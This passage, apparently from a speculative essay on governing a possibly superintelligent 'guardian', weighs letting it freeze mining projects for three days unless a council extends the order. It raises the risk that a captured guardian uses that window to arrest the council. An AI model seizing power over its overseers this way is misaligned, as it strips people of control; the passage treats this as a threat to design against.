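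The domains could instead make each emergency order expire very quickly. The guardian could, for example, freeze any project for three days without asking anyone, and the freeze would then end unless the council extended it. This would keep most of the protection against threats that spread within hours, and the mining community would lose three days' ore if the guardian made an honest mistake. But three days might be enough for a captured guardian to arrest the council, and a superintelligent one might need much less time.
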